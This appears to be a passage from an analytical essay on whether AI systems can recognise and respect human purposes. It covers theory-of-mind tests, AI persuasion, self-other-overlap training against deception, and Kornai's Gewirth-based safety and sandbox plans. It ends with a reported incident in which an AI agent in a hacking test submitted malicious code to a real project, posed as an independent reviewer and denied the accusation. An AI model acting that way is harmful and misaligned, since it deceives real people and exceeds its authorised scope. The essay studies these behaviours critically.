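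Researchers have given written versions of these tasks to language models, and the early results were hard to interpret. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) credits Michal Kosinski with finding that GPT-3.5 got 93 percent right, about the level of a nine-year-old. For a study Kosinski published in 2024, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks, which the models could not have memorised. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4, a newer model, solved about as many of these as six-year-olds do. The newer model is unlikely to have been worse at reasoning about beliefs, so these comparisons with children probably depend heavily on the choice of tasks.

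Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 how fragile the earlier successes were. In one standard task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn and would no longer hold the false belief. GPT-3.5 passed many of the original tasks but failed after changes like this. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues compared models with people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did about as well as people on false beliefs but had trouble recognising faux pas.

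More recent tests require models to act on what others believe. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, gave six models a simulated building with several characters in it. The models had to give characters particular beliefs by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms, without telling them anything. For example, to make Sally wrongly believe that the ball is in the basket, a model has to let her see it there, then send her out before moving it. Some goals involved beliefs about beliefs, such as making one character think that another believes something.

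GPT-5 succeeded at about 80 percent of the 600 tasks and was the only model to outperform the 40 human participants. The comparison is not exact, because the people used a click-and-drag display and had first passed two easy versions of the task. GPT-5 was also less consistent than they were when the same problem was set in a hospital, a hotel, a military base, a government building or a wedding reception. Someone who understands what Sally has seen should find her equally easy to predict in any of these settings.

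Researchers still disagree about whether false-belief tests measure understanding. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites a 2025 objection that the tests assume a consistency models lack. If a child says that Sally will look in the basket, we expect the child to act accordingly, for example by hiding a sweet in the box to keep it from Sally. A model might answer correctly and then behave as though Sally knew everything.

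Slater and colleagues' results partly support this objection. The researchers also gave the models a question-and-answer version of each task. On false-belief tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of passing the acting version were about an eighth of its odds of passing the question version. For GPT-5, they found no clear difference. Some models are therefore inconsistent in this way, but the inconsistency does not seem unavoidable in language models.

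A model might also answer correctly by imitation, having learned from similar stories that "she looked in the basket" usually comes next. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) examined 41 openly released models. Larger models were more sensitive to what a character could know, but the statistics of language did not fully explain the same effect in humans. Some of what looks like reasoning about minds may therefore be learnable from text alone, while people seem to use something more.

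*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* examines the inside of models, whereas nearly all earlier work examined only their answers. It reports that a model reuses the same internal slot for a belief about a belief as for a simple belief. If other researchers confirm this, it would be evidence that models represent beliefs in an organised way rather than merely repeating familiar endings. It would not show that models understand what it is like to be mistaken, but a machine does not need that understanding to recognise that Albert is looking for jewellery in the wrong drawer.

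### Persuasion as indirect evidence

Changing someone's mind seems to require some idea of what they already think. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The AI systems shifted people's views on British policy issues by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for hours. In a later experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more than a control group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more than the control group.

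The AI systems seem to have won the policy arguments mainly by saying more. They wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, whereas debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. An AI system limited to human speed and length did no better than coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across humans and AI systems, the number of checkable claims closely predicted how far people changed their minds, and did so better than the number of accurate claims.

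A persuader can give many facts without knowing anything about the listener. The limited AI system matched coached debaters, who could presumably tell something about their partners. It may have read people as well as they did, or reading people may not have helped much. Human persuaders who said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or listening were no more persuasive than those who had relied on facts. The donation experiment does less to rule out skill at reading people, because the researchers did not repeat it with a slower AI system. But even there, they had told the system to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

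A more direct test would be to send some participants replies that the AI had written for someone else with the same opinion. If those replies worked just as well, the AI's success would not depend on recognising what a particular person thinks or wants.

### Giving machines something like mirroring

Some researchers have tried to build machines that represent themselves and others in the same way. Bennett and Maruyama (2021), in *Philosophical Specification of Empathetic Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, propose a system whose symbols get their meaning from the states of its own sensors and moving parts. It would use the same symbol when it performs an action and when it sees someone else perform it. If it had something like hunger, its symbol for reaching for food would be linked to its own experiences of needing food. When it saw someone open a fridge, it could use these experiences to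 infer what that person wanted.

This is a specification, not an experiment. The system would have to identify what Albert was doing before it could apply its own experience to him, as people must when they map a hand's action onto a foot. The shared symbol does not explain how a machine with wheels and a battery would do this. Bennett and Maruyama also argue that a system that only mimics cannot infer anyone's goals or beliefs, and they give GPT-3 as an example. That claim is harder to defend for later language models, even if they learned mostly from text, because GPT-5 can arrange what other characters believe.

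Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, trained existing language models to process information about themselves and others more similarly. They were inspired by evidence that unusually altruistic people show more overlap in brain activity between their own distress and other people's. The method has three steps:

1. **Write matched prompts.** In one prompt the model itself wants to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob wants the object and the model has to suggest a room to him.
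2. **Measure the difference.** The researchers record the activity in one layer of the network for each prompt and calculate the mean squared difference.
3. **Reduce it.** They adjust the network so that the two patterns of activity become more alike.

They then tested the models in a story where both the model and Bob want a valuable object, but only the model knows which room it is in. Bob asks the model where the object is, and sending him to the room with the cheap object counts as deception. The table gives the percentage of deceptive answers.

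| Model | Before training | Told to be honest | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.6 | 73.2 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100 | 100 | 9.4 |
| CalmeRys-78B | 100 | 100 | 2.7 |

The figures depend on the version of the experiment. The conference abstract of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* gives deception rates for Mistral of 95.2 percent before training and 15.9 percent after. The effect did not always carry over to new stories. In one about a treasure hunt, deception disappeared in the two larger models but stayed at almost 100 percent in Mistral.

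The results from before the training are the most important evidence about detection. The models learned from the story what Bob wanted and used this to mislead him. In a separate test where the model and Bob had seen the same object in different places, all three models always said correctly where Bob thought it was. The training therefore changed how the models treated Bob, but they could already represent his goals and beliefs. Too much overlap could even damage that ability, since a model that represented Bob exactly as it represented itself could not tell that he was mistaken. After training, the largest model's accuracy on the object-location test fell to 95.2 percent.

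A second experiment by Carauleanu and colleagues illustrates this danger. Two simulated agents moved around a space with a real goal and a fake one, and only the blue agent knew which was which. One version of the blue agent earned a reward for luring the red agent to the fake goal, and an honest version did not. The honest version had more self-other overlap, and with enough trials this difference identified the deceptive version every time. But the researchers measured overlap by comparing the blue agent's internal activity when the red agent was nearby and when it was out of range. An agent that failed to detect others at all would have perfect overlap on this measure, and the honest version could ignore the red agent and go straight to the goal.

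### Mirror-like patterns in Frog and Toad

Something like mirroring might also develop without anyone building it in. Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, looked for it in small networks that learned to play a simple game called Frog and Toad. Two characters move across a landscape, losing energy on rough ground. A character with no energy is stuck until it catches a fly or its partner helps it, and the partner cannot get far ahead in the meantime. On each turn a character can hop, jump for a fly, leap over five spaces or give up a unit of energy to help its partner.

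Wyrick trained the networks to choose Frog's best action, using about six million game positions that a program had labelled. He then looked for units that became more active both when Frog was in distress and when Toad was. A unit's score is the smaller of the two increases, so a unit that responds to only one character scores little or nothing. For example, one unit's average activity was about 0.003 when neither character was in distress and 0.039 when Toad was. It rose slightly more for Frog, so its score was about 0.036. The index for a whole network is the average score of its N units:

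index = (1/N) × Σ min(increase for Frog, increase for Toad)

Wyrick saved more than 3,500 snapshots of networks in training across 50 combinations of settings. The highest index values he lists are around 0.012 and the lowest are below 0.0005. In one network he studied closely, four of the 17 first-layer units responded to both characters' distress.

However, the index reached its peak early in training, soon after a network had learned to play reasonably well, and then fell steadily while the network went on improving. If mirror-like units were needed for good play, one would expect them to persist. The connections between units also count against a special role in helping. Wyrick identified three pathways:

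- **Leaping.** The four mirror-like units fed a pathway that led almost entirely to Frog's leap, which gets Frog away from rough ground.
- **Helping without mirroring.** Units that responded mainly to Toad's distress led directly to the help action.
- **Helping with some mirroring.** Another pathway to the help action combined signals from both kinds of unit.

Frog's network could thus detect that Toad was in trouble and respond without the mirror-like units. Wyrick interprets the mixed pathway as a form of affective empathy, in which the network treats Toad's distress as if it were Frog's own. But the game represents distress in either character by the number 9, so a unit that responds to any 9 would get a high score. Such a unit should respond more to two 9s, and the four units did respond most when both characters were in distress. A better test would use different codes for the two characters'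 distress, then switch off any mirror-like units to see whether the network still helped.

Wyrick acknowledges that the networks are not aware of themselves as agents and that nobody has tested the index more widely. He also mentions finding similar patterns in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, but gives no details.

### What a machine needs instead

A machine does not need mirror-like hardware to detect purposes. Orseau and colleagues' program picked out goal-directed movement using only a map, a list of possible goals and a way of comparing explanations. Language models have no limbs with which to mirror movement, but the best of them can use what others have seen to influence what those others believe. Frog and Toad gives a small example, a network that contains mirror-like units but can respond to its partner's needs without them.

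A machine needs some knowledge of what humans are likely to want, and resembling us could make that knowledge easier to acquire. People who have been thirsty can guess at once why a stranger is looking for a tap. A machine that had learned only from physics might take much longer to think of thirst, and longer still to understand why someone would fast for a month or queue overnight for a concert ticket. But language models have already learned a great deal about such goals from human writing, so a machine could acquire this knowledge without sharing our needs. Relying on resemblance could also mislead it. If a machine that never tires judged humans by its own case, it might conclude that a person who lay down had abandoned her plans.

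Kornai was right that a machine is not guaranteed to recognise human purposes, but its lack of mirror neurons is a weak reason to expect it to fail. A capable machine that watched ordinary adults for long enough, and could read what they say about themselves, would have plenty of evidence that they pursue purposes and give reasons for them. It would have much less evidence about a newborn, someone in the last stage of dementia or an unresponsive patient. Human observers have the same difficulty, and a machine that learned about these people mainly from human writing could also learn our mistakes.

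## Whether a machine that recognises human purposes would respect them

A con artist often understands what his victims want better than their friends do, and uses this knowledge to rob them. A machine could similarly learn our purposes without accepting that they give us any moral claims on it, or accept those claims and then ignore them. Kornai hoped a mathematical proof would prevent both.

### A moral theorem

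Kornai argued in 2014 that if Gewirth's argument for the Principle of Generic Consistency (PGC) were a theorem, any machine that acted for purposes and could reason about them would have to accept the principle, whatever its other goals. He wanted a moral guarantee of the kind mathematics provides. For example, mathematicians proved in the nineteenth century that nobody can construct a square with exactly the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass, so a superintelligent machine could not do it either, whatever its goals.

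Kornai turned to mathematics because he thought no physical safeguard could be reliable enough. Natural causes produce a mass extinction roughly once in a hundred million years, and he thought artificial general intelligence should be no more dangerous than that. To meet that standard, a machine performing up to 10<sup>56</sup> logical operations a year could make at most one fatal error in 10<sup>64</sup> operations. The best physical measurements are accurate to only about one part in 10<sup>12</sup>. Long mathematical proofs can contain mistakes that experts miss for years, so Kornai wanted an argument simple enough for many people to check. He expected it only to stop machines from destroying humanity, not to make them kind.

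However, a proof of the PGC would not restrain a machine the way geometry does. No machine can square the circle, but one willing to contradict itself can kill people. The proof would protect us only if the machine acted on its conclusion. The proof is also no more reliable than its premises, and the computer-checked version contains one that many of Gewirth's critics would reject. No amount of checking could reduce the risk that this premise is false to one in 10<sup>64</sup>.

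### Kornai's three responses to the problem of recognition

Even a machine that followed Gewirth's PGC might not apply it to us. Kornai asked what would stop a machine without mirror neurons from classing humans as less than agents. Prisoners and people in a famine would be especially easy to misjudge, because they can do little of what they want. The PGC still protects them, since they would pursue their purposes if they could. People have mirror neurons and still call their enemies subhuman, so the worry does not depend on Kornai's neuroscience.

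His first response was that humanity should behave better. He pointed to famines in which drought is nobody's fault but people obstruct food deliveries, and asked why a higher intelligence should look favourably on a species that treats its own members so badly. But under the PGC, the right to life doesn't depend on good conduct. Albert keeps his although he is a burglar, and a starving child has done nothing to forfeit hers. Better conduct would help mainly with a machine that respected only those it admired, or one that learned how to treat people by watching us.

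The second was to build the ability to detect agents into the machine. Kornai thought that a separate device, like the ones that tell military aircraft friend from foe, would be too easy to remove or fool. The machine would need to depend on the ability and value it so highly that it would be as unwilling to lose it as most people would be to lose a large part of their brain. But a machine might value its ability to recognise people because it helps in manipulating them, as a con artist values his understanding of his victims.

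The third was to prove that every agent must recognise other agents. Kornai suggested that a machine might treat whatever looks and acts like an agent as one "just to be on the safe side", but he did not know how to prove that it had to.

### What the precautionary argument would add

Beyleveld and Pattinson published an argument for almost the same rule in 2000, but Kornai does not cite it. They held that an agent must not take an avoidable risk of violating the PGC, and so must treat every ostensible agent as an agent.

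Kornai also wondered whether someone could show that agents ought to equip themselves to detect other agents. The precautionary argument seems to support that claim too. If a machine could learn to tell people from objects but did not, it would be taking an avoidable risk of violating people's rights.

The argument still assumes a lot about the machine, most importantly that it, like Albert, already accepts the PGC as binding. Beyleveld and Pattinson made this clear themselves in 2010. A machine that rejects the principle has no reason to regard mistaking a human for a non-agent as the worse error. It might even regard the time wasted asking our permission as the greater loss.

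The machine must also judge that humans behave enough like agents. If it thought we showed only some of the necessary capacities, the argument would still require it to protect us, but paternalistically. It could keep us fed and healthy but confined. And since the machine would be certain of its own agency, it could put itself first whenever it and a human stood to lose the same thing.

### A machine that denies being an agent

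Albert cannot deny that he is an agent without contradicting himself, because he makes the denial for a purpose. A language model can print the same denial without contradiction if it has no purposes of its own. Gewirth's argument would then not apply to the model, which could still do great damage. Kornai calls such a machine an instrument and holds its creator responsible for what it does, so a court would know whom to blame, but this does not protect the victims. Kornai thought the main threat came from semi-autonomous machines rather than fully autonomous ones.

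He also writes that any machine capable of nondeterministic computation, in which the instructions can leave more than one next step open, has the essential features of agency in Gewirth's sense. That would include a program that shows holiday photographs in random order, even though it does not treat anything as a reason. The argument can bind a machine only if the machine has purposes and can think about what they require.

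Kornai considers the possibility that a group of machines might deny that there is any single "I" to make Albert's seven judgments. He compares this to a firing squad, which spreads responsibility so that no one soldier feels like the killer, and answers that everyone who contributes to a violation shares the guilt. His answer is convincing for soldiers, who are agents and know what the squad is for, but less so for a thousand small programs, none of which understands what the group is doing.

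Kornai also draws on Kierkegaard's view that someone who lets conflicting drives run unchecked is hardly a person. This may be true, but a group of programs without a unified self has no evident reason to want one.

### Beings of higher status

A machine might agree that humans are agents and still think that full rights begin at a higher level, just as many people place the minimum for full moral status above sheep. Philosophers have discussed this possibility for humans whose abilities might be greatly enhanced by drugs or genetic changes. In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), Allen Buchanan argued that all beings who can give and respond to reasons have the same status, however far some of them exceed the minimum. He doubted that anyone could describe an ability that would put a being in a higher class, rather than make it better at what people already do.

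Jeff McMahan took the possibility of a being with higher moral status than persons more seriously in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009). Most people think the gap in mental abilities between animals and persons justifies a difference in status. A similar gap between persons and a superior being might then justify another difference, and the superior being's interests might justify sacrificing a person. Buchanan's reply depends on our inability to imagine the higher ability, but that is weak evidence that it cannot exist, since a sheep could not imagine promising and people can still promise.

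Gewirth's argument gives a better answer. The machine can imagine losing its superior intellect while remaining an agent, and it would then still have to claim rights to freedom and well-being. So it cannot base these rights on its superiority, just as Albert cannot base his on his strength. To exclude us, the machine would have to deny that humans are agents, perhaps because our reasons look as crude to it as a dog's motives look to us. But Gewirth's definition requires only that a being choose its purposes and treat them as reasons, however crude those reasons are.

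This answer works only within Gewirth's theory. A machine that based moral status on intelligence from the start would not need to deny that we are agents, and it could cite much human writing about animals in support of its view.

### Living with contradiction

Robert Nozick remarked in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) that philosophers can offer only rational reasons for being rational. Someone who doesn't mind being called irrational can go on believing what he likes. Kornai concedes that the pain of contradiction is relatively mild.

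Contradictions would not necessarily be harder for a computer to handle than for a person. In standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so a naive reasoning program with inconsistent data could conclude anything. But Kornai notes that engineers can already design systems that cope with such data. He is more worried about a machine with conflicting goals that hides one of them from itself. He recommends research on self-deception in both people and machines, and thinks researchers will have to do this work whether or not they pursue his plan.

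Engineers could try to make contradictions affect what a machine does by building it to check every plan against the PGC and abandon any that conflicts with it. This would be very useful if it worked. But the machine would then follow the PGC because the engineers had built it to, and they could have used the same mechanism to enforce some other rule. The proof would help them choose which rule to enforce.

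### Goals, intelligence and restraint by other machines

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. On this view, a machine could be far cleverer than any human and have making paperclips as its only final goal.

Kornai accepts that human experience largely supports the orthogonality thesis, since people are free to choose their final goals. But he argues that intelligence and goals are unlikely to be completely unrelated, and cites a negative correlation between criminality and IQ. This is weak evidence about machines, whose goals do not come from a human upbringing. His main reply is that Gewirth's argument, if it contains no error, would override the thesis for any machine able to understand the argument.

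The two claims conflict less than this suggests, because the PGC restricts how an agent may pursue its goals but leaves it free to choose among many goals. A stamp collector can care about nothing but stamps and still accept that he may not steal them, and a paperclip maker could accept a similar limit. Bostrom could reply that a machine can follow a proof perfectly without taking its conclusion into account when deciding what to do. Whether it did would depend on how its builders had designed or trained it, and greater intelligence alone would not change that.

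Kornai therefore wanted something stronger than a proof of the PGC. He hoped to show that no system of logic could prove more than a suitable basic system unless it also proved the PGC. Machines that rejected the principle would then be weaker reasoners than those that accepted it, and he expected the stronger ones to restrain them. He describes three kinds of power one machine might have over another:

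- **Convincing.** It gives the other machine an argument that changes what the other chooses to do.
- **Controlling.** It ensures that the other acts in a certain way, even if the other would have chosen differently.
- **Emulating.** It predicts exactly what the other will do, and can therefore find whatever argument or evidence would move it.

Kornai says that Attila the Hun would not have followed Gewirth's argument, but that more rational beings could have stopped him. If some higher machine were using Attila for its own ends, a still more rational one could stop that machine. Kornai admits that human society often fails to stop people like Attila, and mentions the Third Reich and Cambodia.

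The theorem Kornai hoped for would not be enough to make a machine respect human purposes. A machine could prove the Principle of Generic Consistency (PGC) and then leave it out of the reasoning it uses to pursue its goals, much as many tax evaders know tax law very well and break it anyway. A ruthless machine could also use all three kinds of power against a conscientious one. For example, if it could emulate the conscientious machine, it could manipulate it. Kornai says that the PGC would also bind a single dominant machine, but nothing would be strong enough to restrain that machine if it ignored the principle.

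### The 2023 revision

Kornai and two colleagues returned to the plan in *Safety without alignment* (2023). Alignment is the attempt to make an AI system act on human intentions or values. They object to this approach because people disagree about values, and because a machine may escape external constraints as its abilities grow. They want a safeguard that strengthens as the machine becomes more rational, and they expect such a machine to be both more capable and safer.

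They propose to develop the machines in a sandbox, a closed environment where a machine can act only on a theorem prover and output only verified proofs. Its tasks would progress from understanding formulas to school word problems, ordinary mathematics and finally moral reasoning. The machine would combine a logical system with one that learns from experience, as language models do. Researchers would translate the signals between the two systems into words so that people could follow them.

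The plan leaves open which part of the machine should be in charge. The article calls this Hume's problem, after Hume's claim that reason is the slave of the passions. People cannot kill themselves by holding their breath, because a more primitive part of the brain takes over, but they can override their instinct to flee and volunteer for dangerous missions. The PGC would restrain a machine only if its conclusions could override the machine's drives, as these volunteers override their instincts. Kornai and his colleagues do not claim to know how to do this, and intend to compare different designs in the sandbox.

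They acknowledge that much of this is still a research plan. The approach also offers little help with recognition. A machine that only proves theorems never has to deal with a person, so its success in the sandbox would be weak evidence of how it would treat one.

The article adds that even a well-meaning machine might find it difficult to respect human purposes. If people could copy and restart the machine without loss, it might see little wrong in switching off another being for an hour. The PGC would allow for this difference, because it protects whatever an agent needs in its own life, and a human needs an uninterrupted heartbeat. But the machine would have to know enough about human bodies to apply the principle correctly.

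### What humans would owe the machine

If the machine is an agent, the PGC gives it the same rights against us. *Precautionary reasoning and AI survival strategies* points out that Gewirth's framework creates obligations even if people disagree about whether AI systems are conscious.

Kornai's group accepts this and rejects what it calls the AI-as-slave paradigm. It takes for granted that people must treat intelligent beings as having dignity, even if those beings have no overt mechanisms for feelings or consciousness. Yet it plans to confine these beings, read their thoughts, alter their programs and sometimes stop them. The group compares the monitoring to a baby monitor and says the machine should have privacy once it can argue for a right to it. It also suggests giving the machine something like pain, for example when its voltage leaves a safe range, provided the machine has a way to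 avoid it. An ethics board would have to approve experiments on the machine once it could feel pain.

Confining a capable machine is more like quarantine than like using a baby monitor. Parents watch a baby for the baby's sake, but researchers would confine the machine mainly for ours, and quarantine also restricts people who have done nothing wrong in order to protect others. Officials who quarantine someone should use no more force than they need and release her when the danger has passed. Nobody knows how to tell when the danger from a powerful machine has passed, so its confinement might never end.

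A machine that understood the PGC could therefore use it to argue for its own release. The argument might be right, and humans might still have good reason to fear releasing the machine. Two agents who both accept the PGC will not necessarily trust each other.

### How current models rank lives

No existing system is known to have accepted Gewirth's argument and acted on it. Researchers have instead looked for signs of how language models value people and animals.

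Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly asked models to choose between two outcomes, then calculated the value for each outcome that best explained each model's choices. For example, a model that is indifferent between saving ten people from one country and saving one from another implicitly values a life from the second country ten times as much as a life from the first. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, rankings that the PGC does not permit.

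The choices are evidence of a pattern in GPT-4o's answers to hypothetical questions, but they may not predict what a model would do as an agent with real tasks. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that small changes in how researchers present such questions can greatly change the values a model seems to have. If GPT-4o had a stable disrespect for Americans, it ought to show up however the question was laid out.

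In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Walter Laurito and colleagues had language models choose between products, scientific papers and films using descriptions written by people or by language models. The models chose the items with AI-written descriptions more often than human judges did. They may have favoured the style, so this is no evidence that they rank machines above people. But the bias could still harm people. If a company uses a model to select job applicants, someone who writes her own letter may lose to someone who paid for an AI-written one, even though nobody has judged that her purposes matter less.

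For *Speciesism in AI* (2025), Monika Jotautaitė and colleagues tested how models respond to discrimination against animals. The models reliably recognised discriminatory statements but rarely condemned them. When they had to choose, they saved one human over several animals more often than human participants did. But they tended to favour an animal if it was described as more mentally capable than a human. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that models may be weighing mental capacity rather than species. This would spare animals some prejudice, but a machine that came to regard itself as much more capable than humans could use the same rule to favour itself over us.

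### The software maintainer

In July 2026, real people became targets during a test of AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates new models, was running hacking challenges on simulated networks. It had given the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, most of them by Mythos 5, a restricted model from Anthropic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5's out-of-scope actions came from nine of its 43 runs.

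| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent looking for a way into the simulated network found a real software project on the code-sharing site GitHub and wrongly concluded that it was connected to the challenge. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the developer's email address used a domain that the agent had also seen in the test network's records. The agent submitted a change containing malicious code to the project and created a second account to pose as an independent reviewer.

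Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, publicly warned the project's maintainer. The agent denied the accusation and posted a comment from its second account contradicting him. According to a summary of its reasoning reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026), it planned to delay that comment so it would look like "independent feedback rather than coordinated". Demir did not know he was arguing with a machine and began to doubt himself, but he ran the code in a secure environment and confirmed it was malicious. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

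The agent had some grasp of what would persuade a maintainer. An apparently independent review is useful only if its reader does not know who wrote it, so the agent was planning around other people's beliefs. This is good evidence of detection, in the limited sense that people's goals and beliefs affected its plans.

It is harder to say whether the agent failed to accept that these people had claims. AISI could not establish how far the agent understood that it was acting against real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) quotes the agent's reasoning that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but also reports that the agent seems to have taken the developers for part of the test. AISI found other contributing causes, including an error in the instructions that led the agent, in some runs, to believe it could not solve the challenge without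 going beyond the intended task, and the lack of a specific instruction not to deceive people online. Yet the agent also took such actions in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly.

Two studies published in October 2026 tested these explanations. Anthropic replayed the incident from a point in the original record. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. The circumstances alone therefore do not explain the attack, since the other models usually did not begin it in the same position.

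Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran simulated versions of the test for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other developers' models, but the problem was especially marked in Mythos 5.

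A model that gives the right answer to a direct question but acts against it looks like Kornai's "I know I shouldn't, but". The comparison is uncertain, because the model may not be using that knowledge while it works on a task. Some models can likewise say what a character believes but fail to act on it. Either way, a developer learns little about whether a model will respect people by asking it.

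Mythos 5's reasoning about simulated people also resembles that of the sceptic in the precautionary argument, who says that for all he knows there are no other agents. A model under test has more reason to doubt this than Albert does, since researchers do invent people to deceive it. But attacking the maintainer wronged him if he was real, while the agent would have lost only one route to its goal by holding back if he was not. Accepting an invalid reason to think he was simulated is the opposite of precaution. The targets in Järviniemi's experiments were in fact simulated, so the attacks harmed nobody. By Beyleveld and Pattinson's standard, a machine bound by the PGC would still have violated it, because it had no good reason to believe that the targets weren't real.
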